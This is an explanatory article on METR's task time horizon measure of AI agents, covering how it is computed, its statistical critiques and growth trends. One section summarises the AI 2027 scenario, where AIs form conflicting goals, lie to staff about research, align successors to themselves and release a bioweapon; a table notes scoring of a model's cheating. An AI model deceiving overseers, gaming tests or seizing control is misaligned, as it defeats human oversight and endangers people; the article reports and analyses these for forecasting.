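# Task time horizons as a measure of AI agency in the takeover scenarios of 2025

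## What is a task time horizon, and why does it matter to takeover scenarios?

A task time horizon measures what an AI agent can do in terms of human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). The paper reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Some forecasters extended this steady trend to estimate when AI systems would be able to automate AI research. One such estimate accompanies *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a story of the near future that gives dates for its events and has two endings,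 one in which AI systems take control of the world and kill nearly everyone.

In this field, an agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the software (called a scaffold) executes it and returns the result, and the model produces its next step, until it submits an answer or reaches its limit on time or text. Unlike a chatbot that replies once, an agent can get an error message and try something else, so it makes sense to ask how large a piece of work it can complete.

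### The clock runs for the human

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. One three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files, run.sh, run.txt, run.py or run.md, is a shell script. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In nine minutes, a competent person can find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In just under an hour, they can write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code to speed up a tool for testing trades on past data, with a target of a thirtyfold speed-up and all existing functions intact. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks anyone might commission as standalone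 projects take about an hour.

They then gave AI agents the same tasks and fitted a curve to the successes and failures to estimate the task length at which each agent's chance of success drops to 50%. The estimate was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from the spring of 2025. Horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter.

According to the list of common questions in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running measurements, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes a human expert. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite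 it, and they need to look up less. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

Running all weekend does not show that an agent has a long time horizon, because it may have spent the weekend repeating itself or working through many small jobs. METR counts work as a single task only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

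The two hours refer to the time METR's testers would need. They are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task without context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups of people on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon is therefore considerably less than a day's work by an engineer who knows the project. The horizon is also not a sharp limit. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, was tested on a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

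### Ngo's ladder and Cotra's training horizon

Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of using human time in this way to Richard Ngo's 2023 blog post *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. The post treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, as a matter of degree rather than a single threshold. Ngo calls an AI a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of intellectual work when the experts are given time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to outdo people at trivia and at recognising objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI would have to outdo them at exams, legal opinions and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a start-up, writing an operating system and making new scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would have to outdo them at more or less everything, since Ngo thought that people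 can almost always break longer projects into parts. He judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

Ngo's definition also puts a time limit only on the humans. It requires an AI to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's measure requires an AI to succeed half the time on a suite of mostly software tasks. A model with a 110-minute horizon on METR's measure is therefore far from meeting Ngo's definition of a 110-minute AGI.

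A reader of Ngo's post objected that the kind of work a task involves matters more than how long it takes, which also bears on METR's measure. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing a month of research for a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) are both one-month tasks. The reader thought that AI might soon manage the summary, if it couldn't already, but that language models would never manage the research, because it means building a web of new concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once. He still expected this to happen over a shorter period than someone without his framework would guess, because he thought staying coherent over time was a hard problem in itself, one that people struggle with too.

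One of his reasons was the cost of training AI on long tasks, for which he cited the draft report on AI timelines that Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. Cotra also wrote of "horizon length", but she meant something different by it. She explained on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that the effective horizon length is how long a model must act during training before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. Each such stretch counts as one data point. For a language model that learns by predicting text, the stretch is a single word. For a model that plays StarCraft, it could be a ten-minute match, and for an animal under natural selection, it is the years until it reproduces or fails to.

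Cotra needed this quantity to estimate how much computation training would take. Larger models need more data points, and if each data point takes an hour of experience instead of a second, the computation required rises by orders of magnitude. Her estimates for training a model of roughly the human brain's size ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 arithmetic operations, and she attributed that range mainly to uncertainty about what counts as a data point.

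Cotra's horizon describes a training problem, while METR's describes how a finished agent performs on a set of tests. A model trained mostly to predict one word at a time is near the bottom of Cotra's scale but can still have a METR horizon of an hour or more. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, notes this difference in a footnote to *Beyond The Last Horizon* and traces its own usage to Ngo. But it uses Cotra's idea to explain why AI finds long tasks hard. Companies train their models mainly on short exercises that are easy to grade, and they cannot run a model through a billion attempts at a long task such as founding a company.

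### The chain in *AI 2027*

A takeover scenario is a concrete account of how AI systems could gain lasting control over the world against the wishes of the people who built them. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is one example. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that many people had talked about a possible takeover without working out what it would look like, and that his team wrote the scenario to fill that gap.

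The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Through 2025 and 2026, its agents get better at longer tasks, but unevenly. Its model of early 2026, Agent-1, solves well-specified coding problems very quickly and helps OpenBrain make algorithmic progress 50% faster, yet it does badly at simple long tasks, such as finishing a video game it hasn't seen before. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. In early 2027, the agents become good enough to do all the coding. They then take over the rest of AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. In a summary by the AI Futures Project, research runs 4 times as fast once OpenBrain has superhuman coders, 25 times as fast with superhuman AI researchers, and 2,000 times as fast with artificial superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at every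 cognitive task. Getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

During that year, OpenBrain's staff stop understanding much of what their systems are doing, and the systems develop long-term goals that conflict with human ones. The AIs lie about the results of research that could expose them, and they work to align their successors to themselves. When staff discover the lying, a small group of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down, with a Chinese rival only months behind. In the "race" ending, they carry on. The government deploys the AI throughout the military and in policymaking, and AI-run industry builds large numbers of robots. In 2030, once the AI no longer needs people, it releases a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a design that humans can monitor, and the resulting superintelligence answers to a committee of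 company leaders and officials.

METR's measurements bear on one step in this chain, from longer tasks to automated coding. In *Timelines Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper. One of their two methods extends METR's trend to a horizon they judged sufficient for the job. The other starts with a benchmark of AI research tasks and treats the time horizon as one of several gaps between that benchmark and real work. Both methods stop at the superhuman coder, and a separate "takeoff" forecast covers how quickly research would accelerate after that. The case for misaligned goals rests on an argument about how hard it is to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The race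 and slowdown endings share the same events up to automated research, so a given rate of horizon growth doesn't make one ending more likely than the other.

Even the choice of 2027 did not come from METR's trend. Lifland says that work on the scenario began in early 2024, about a year before METR published, and that its pace matched what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then believed. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things other than long-horizon work, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such work might be enough. METR's data arrived late in the project, and the team thought it was flawed but still the most useful thing available to extrapolate from. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

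### Why long tasks look like agency

People use the time horizon to help forecast dates, but they also read it as a measure of agency, a loose term for several things a takeover would seem to need, including planning and steady pursuit of a goal. This reading is natural because a person who spends eight hours on a program has to plan, notice when an approach has failed and keep track of the goal, and it seems that an agent which finishes the same program must have done something similar. Lifland describes "long-horizon agency" in much the same way, as breaking a problem down, telling whether one is making progress and, above all, reliably noticing and correcting mistakes.

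The way agents fail on long tasks lends this some support. The AI Futures Project points out that people do not have horizons in the same sense. A programmer's skill, good or poor, shows in short programs as well as long ones. Anthropic's Claude, playing a Pokémon game, spent hours wandering through levels that a person would finish in minutes, and often seemed to forget where it was or repeat what it had already done. This looks more like confusion about how to be an agent than a lack of knowledge.

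Kwa and colleagues found that some of this confusion became less common as horizons grew. They examined 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating an action that did not work accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, against 8 for GPT-4, and poor planning or choice of tools was no rarer than before. The two sets are not quite comparable, since o1 succeeded at more tasks and so the ones it failed were harder. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and skill with tools, which are a mix of agency in the everyday sense and competence.

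METR claims less for time horizons than many of its readers do. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that all the tasks in one of its suites are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could stand in for a person on a three-year project, because none of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a human.

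This raises two separate questions. The first is whether the date is sound, which depends on whether horizons will keep growing as they have and whether an agent that reaches a given horizon on METR's tasks could really take over a company's coding. The second is whether the horizon measures the right thing. The agents in METR's tests receive a clear goal and work towards it with nobody trying to stop them, whereas the AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027* choose their own goals, hide them from the people watching them and pursue them for years.

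## How is an AI model's time horizon measured?

Both questions depend on how METR arrives at a figure such as o3's 110 minutes. It chooses a set of tasks, times people doing them and fits a curve to the AI agents' results. Most of the objections concern the human times, because METR expresses every horizon as the time tasks take people.

### Tasks from one second to thirty hours

The 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues used come from three suites. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Each has written instructions (usually a few paragraphs at most), some starting files or documents, and a program that scores the result. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, all with a nominal length of eight hours. One of them is to recover as much as possible of the original performance of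 a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) are in scrambled order.

The remaining 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions or SWAA, take people between one and 30 seconds. They include completing a single word of code and picking out the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them because the longer tasks were too hard to measure the oldest models. GPT-3 failed every HCAST task but got 65% of the SWAA tasks right, and GPT-2 got 40%. METR wrote the SWAA tasks before running any model on them, to avoid favouring one model over another. Few tasks take between 30 seconds and about four minutes, where the bulk of HCAST starts, so METR cannot measure horizons in that range well.

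David Rein, a co-author of the paper, gave Daniel Filan (2026) three reasons for the focus on software in *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. The dangers that worry METR most depend on skill in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. AI companies also put much of their effort into these fields, and a program can check the answers, which is harder to do for a short story. Rein accepted that this choice may overstate what the same systems can do in other fields. METR has since moved to a larger suite, and METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

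### Timing the people

METR calls a person's timed attempt at a task a baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. On HCAST, contractors worked in the same computing environment as the agents and aimed for a target score, while METR recorded their screens to catch cheating. For SWAA, METR's own staff answered the questions in a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, too much for a task that takes two seconds. On RE-Bench, people instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so their scores showed what a competent person achieves in that time.

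For the other tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. This is the square root of the product if there are two times, the cube root if there are three, and so on. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because some people take several times as long as others, and the slowest would dominate an ordinary average. It also predicted the agents' success better. According to METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

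Rein said that METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of relevant expertise to time on its tasks, because timing people picked at random, who don't do this work, would be pointless. Filan objected that multiplying 67 by 34 on paper and solving a simple kind of differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, yet the equation seems harder because fewer people can solve it at all. Rein replied that METR wants to leave out that kind of difficulty. AI systems already answer questions on many tests that only specialists can answer, but the same systems have trouble with everyday jobs such as booking a flight. He thought that with expertise factored out, the time a task takes might reflect something like the number of actions it requires, which would bring the measure closer to agency, but he called this an open question.

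### Passing and failing

Each agent attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools the people had. Most models used the same simple scaffold, which let them run Python code and enter commands. METR gave o1 and its preview version different scaffolds because those two models struggled to use tools. It developed the scaffolds on separate practice tasks to avoid tailoring them to the test.

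METR then turned every score into a pass or a fail. On HCAST, an agent passes if it reaches the target the human contractors were aiming for. On RE-Bench, it has to match the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues also tried giving partial credit, which put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at nearly two hours. They considered this too generous, since it is easier to score half marks on average than to match a person half the time.

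### The curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a set of passes and fails for each agent. It relates them with this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, and t is the time the task takes a human. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Large positive numbers give a value close to 1, large negative numbers give a value close to 0, and zero gives exactly one half.

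The other two symbols describe the agent. Its 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. An agent with a high β completes nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer. Since the formula uses logarithms, success depends on the ratio between h and t. Going from a ten-minute task to a twenty-minute one therefore reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

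For each agent, METR finds the values of h and β that make the agent's record of passes and failures most probable. METR groups close variants of a task, such as a small crossword and a slightly larger one, into families. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, so four variants of one task together count as much as two separate tasks.

The method borrows from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues replaced the estimated difficulty with the time humans take to complete each task. As a result, an agent's ability is measured in minutes, and its horizon doesn't depend on how other agents did.

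As an example, take o3's horizon of 110 minutes and suppose that its 80% horizon is five times shorter, or 22 minutes. That is the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found across models, not METR's own fit for o3. The slope is easiest to find by writing the formula in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and at 22 minutes h/t is 5. So 5^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. An eight-hour task has t = 480 minutes. Then β(ln 110 − ln 480) is about −1.27, and σ(−1.27) is about 0.22. The agent should succeed on about 22% of its attempts at tasks more than four times as long as its horizon. The same curve gives the following chances at other lengths:

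| Length of task for a human | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 34% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

The curve averages over different kinds of tasks, so it can be far off for any one kind. On the seven RE-Bench problems, o3's measured success rate was 40%, nearly twice what the curve in this example predicts for eight-hour tasks.

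### What the percentages hide

On tasks near its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts in a row would all have succeeded on only one task in 64. Most of the uncertainty about whether GPT-5 would succeed therefore came from which task it faced. Trying again would help on the tasks with mixed results, but probably not on those it always failed.

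Kwa and colleagues found that when a task was harder for one agent than its length suggested, it tended to be harder for others too, so something other than length must be making these tasks easy or hard. They also modified a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, giving the files meaningless names and telling the searcher less about where to look. o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%, even though people's time rose from 24 minutes to 53. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. With less information, it searched more widely.

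METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve as the 50% horizon, as h × (1/4)^(1/β), rather than measuring it separately. Kwa points out in METR's January note that an agent can get better at very long tasks, flatten its curve, and end up with a lower 80% horizon, even though it has got worse at nothing. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, because the formula gives such failures almost no probability. When METR (2026) reviewed its statistical choices in March, it took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon of any model it had measured, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The same review reports that METR had just corrected a mistaken software setting that made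 all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Other reasonable curves gave recent models 80% horizons up to twice as long as the standard method does. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes instead that the published 80% figures are about ten times too high, because METR's formula ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Since analysts disagree even about whether the published figures are too high or too low, the 80% horizon is a poor guide to how long a task one can safely hand over to a model. However, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days, so the choice of percentage makes little difference to the trend.

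Kwa notes that some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, and in the worked example the 99% horizon is about half a minute. But METR doesn't publish such figures, and Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

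### Why METR trusts the slope

METR estimates its margin of error by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result many times on random resamples of the data. For each resample, it draws task families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the agent's attempts at each task, then refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. METR samples at all three levels because agents tend to succeed or fail on similar tasks together, and treating those tasks as unrelated would make the results look more certain than they are.

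METR's estimates have wide ranges. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is three and a half hours or six and a half, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. One reason for the uncertainty is that few tasks are close to the horizon in length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, counts 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025, and points out that passing one or two more of them noticeably raises a model's horizon.

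The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon, because the errors are largely shared across models. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's measured horizon would be too long. If they were all too long by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic scale would be higher but have the same slope, so the doubling time would not change. Kwa and colleagues estimate the doubling time at 207 days, with a range of 166 to 240, or about 19% either way.

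The growth rate of the time horizon also matters more for forecasting than its current length. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which o1 starts with a horizon of 39 minutes and the horizon doubles every 218 days. AI then reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Reaching it would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years, if o1's true horizon were only half as long, but 4.8 more years if each doubling took twice as long.

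### Are the human times good enough?

The bootstrap reshuffles tasks and attempts but leaves the human times as they are, so the ranges do not account for errors in those times. Nathan Witkin makes this complaint, among others, in *Against the METR graph*, which Transformer, a publication about AI, ran in January 2026. Witkin thinks the human times are so poor that no useful conclusions can be drawn from the graph. By his count, METR had about three successful baselines per task. The people came mainly from the professional networks of METR's staff, and many of them did several tasks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but the bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin argues that most of them would have earned more by working slowly. METR gave Transformer no comment before publication. Kwa's note, from the same month, doesn't mention Witkin but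 discusses some of the same problems.

METR's March review estimates that four out of five individual human baselines fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. With three baselines whose errors are independent, the geometric mean should fall within a factor of about 1.8 equally often. That is a large error for one task, though much of it averages out over a whole suite. To test this, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of human times, which made little difference to the trend. This test covers only random error, so it would not reveal whether METR's contacts are consistently slower or faster than other engineers.

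Witkin has good reason to think the times are too long. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Staff who knew METR's code were also many times faster than contractors at fixing it, and METR says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

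Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 succeeded, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below half. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours, but METR's average ignores this. Kwa and colleagues say that it would have been impractical to collect enough attempts to use the failures properly, and that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more, so it may have driven some people away from the hard tasks as well as slowing down those who finished. When Kwa and colleagues applied their own formula to the human attempts, failures included, people who were paid for up to eight hours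 on a task had a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low, but with failures counted this way, o3 had already overtaken the people it was being compared with.

METR's researchers had no usable baseline for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves, partly from informal test runs and similar tasks. Rein recalled that one of these tasks was probably an attack on a modified version of MD5, an old method for making digital fingerprints of files. The March review found that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, four out of five estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. It adds that the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This had little effect on the 50% horizon for models released before Claude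 Opus 4.5. METR thinks a correction might lower the horizon by about 30% for the strongest models of early 2026, but it cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Witkin also objects that some of the answers are public. Of the 46 HCAST families, he could check 35, and 11 of those consisted of tasks with published solutions, which AI models may have seen in training. METR's March review recalculated horizons using only its private tasks, and most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, mainly because it had done so well on the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's recalculation covers the later suite and excludes only tasks that METR itself has made public, so it may miss solutions published elsewhere.

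Defenders of the graph usually say that these errors affect the level of the line but not its slope. Witkin disagrees because he doubts that the errors are the same for tasks of every length. A specialist could hardly answer a three-second question any faster, but might finish an "eight-hour" task in far less time. Correcting for this would shorten the time estimates for long tasks and make progress look slower. In an exchange with readers on Transformer, he said that the graph should not change anyone's mind, except perhaps someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering.

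He is right about the direction, but the effect over six years is limited. Horizons grew by a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes. If the times for long tasks are five times too long and those for the shortest are correct, o3's horizon is 22 minutes, horizons doubled a little over nine times, and the doubling time rises from about seven months to about eight and a half. Kwa makes a similar argument from the wide range of task lengths. The problem is more serious over shorter periods. Horizons doubled only about five times between GPT-4's release in 2023 and the spring of 2025, and the same error would remove more than two of those doublings. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much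 progress sped up in 2025.

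## How fast have horizons grown, and can they still be measured?

Between 2019 and late 2026, the 50% time horizon of the best AI models grew from two seconds to about a working week. METR changed its tasks twice and corrected its calculations once during this period, so the published figures do not form a single series. In the table below, TH1 is the original suite of 170 tasks, TH1.1 is the suite of 228 tasks METR introduced in January 2026, and TH2 is the suite with much longer tasks that followed in November.

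| Model | Released | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on a later suite | Later suite and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | TH1.1, before March 2026 correction |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour | TH1.1, before correction |
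| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 2 hours | TH1.1, before correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | TH1.1, before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | TH1.1, before correction |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (range 5 to 66) | TH1.1, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | – | at least 16 hours (range 8.5 to 55) | TH1.1, corrected |
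| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | – | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | TH1.1, corrected; depends on how METR scores cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | about a working week | TH2, from press reports |

METR published most of the paired figures, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, in January 2026. That comparison gives o3 a horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks, while the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives 110. The values for GPT-3.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

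### Why the doubling times differ

Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days covered models up to the spring of 2025. By January 2026, METR had measured the later models of that year too, and its figure for the original tasks was 196 days. The same release gave five more doubling times, depending on the suite and on the date from which METR started counting:

| Models released since | TH1 | TH1.1 |
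|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over a year. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, doubling every 131 days by about 7, and doubling every 89 days by about 17.

Growth looks faster when measured from a later starting date. This is true on both the old and new task suites, so the new suite did not create the speed-up, though it did make it sharper. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass without doing the work. On the new suite, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR retested fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. As a result, the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5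 are 6.5 doublings apart on the new suite, compared with 5.7 on the old one.

The two figures for the whole period since 2019 agree partly because they share their earliest data points. METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because running those models on the new suite would have meant rebuilding the software that lets them use tools.

The figure of 89 days rests on the least data. METR suggested in 2025 that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported this. The post treats the January release as confirmation, but it is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because most of the tasks are the same in both suites and METR's whole TH1.1 trend, going back to 2023, rests on 11 leading models. METR gives a margin of error for the trend since 2023 (107 to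 161 days), but none for the trend since 2024.

In January, METR also switched its tests from its own software to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, which could have changed the results even if the models stayed the same. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 after the switch, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, no model's horizon differed by more than three minutes. Most of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1 therefore comes from the tasks and chance.

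### The March correction and other ways to draw the curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a software mistake in its regularisation, the part of a curve-fitting program that penalises extreme slopes. The mistake had made the fitted curves too shallow, which mattered most for the strongest models. These models pass so much of the suite that their 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and a shallower curve reaches that point at a longer task length. The January figures for the newest models are therefore probably a little too long.

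The correction changed the trend little. Even if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were 20% shorter, the largest cut METR reported, the six and a half doublings since the first GPT-4 would fall by only a third of a doubling, and the doubling time would rise by about 5%.

METR tried other curves in its review that month, and outside statisticians have since asked whether the standard one has the right shape. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. In the simpler of their two versions, the chance of success p on a task that takes a human time t follows

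log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability and β is a slope that all models share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI, and the data determine its shape. In METR's formula, f is a straight line, and each model has its own slope.

The fitted f is close to a straight line for most lengths, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a three-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to four fifths of the data, and the curves predicted success on the rest better than the straight-line version did.

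The flat stretch does not explain the speed-up, because growth did not slow once the leading models had passed it. They crossed it between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, and their horizons might have risen quickly then without a matching gain in ability. After that, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 5 hours and 20 minutes nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or about one every 3.7 months.

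Nguyen and Fithian also give METR's approach some support. In their more elaborate version, a task's difficulty can differ from what its length predicts, but the time humans take is still a good guide to difficulty across the suite as a whole. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that a model's release date is used only to place it on the chart, not to calculate its horizon.

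Their results also support giving all models the same slope, which Barry, a METR researcher, had already tried. This did better than METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. It also stops failures on very easy tasks from lengthening a model's 50% horizon.

The human times are a separate source of error. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor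 of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people on its harder tasks, which would bias the trend. Their times would then be too short compared with those on easy tasks, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. Witkin's complaint that contractors took too long on the long tasks implies the opposite bias. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on who attempted which task, which is needed to settle the question.

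### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and by early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, one fewer than before, and the rest have only estimated times. Few tasks in the suite are longer than 16 hours.

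Lee compares METR's suite with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that has become too easy for leading models, whose scores have clustered at 88 to 93% since 2024. METR's time-horizon estimates have no maximum, so they keep rising as models improve, but the upper limit of the range rises far above the estimate because hardly any tasks are left that the model cannot do. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

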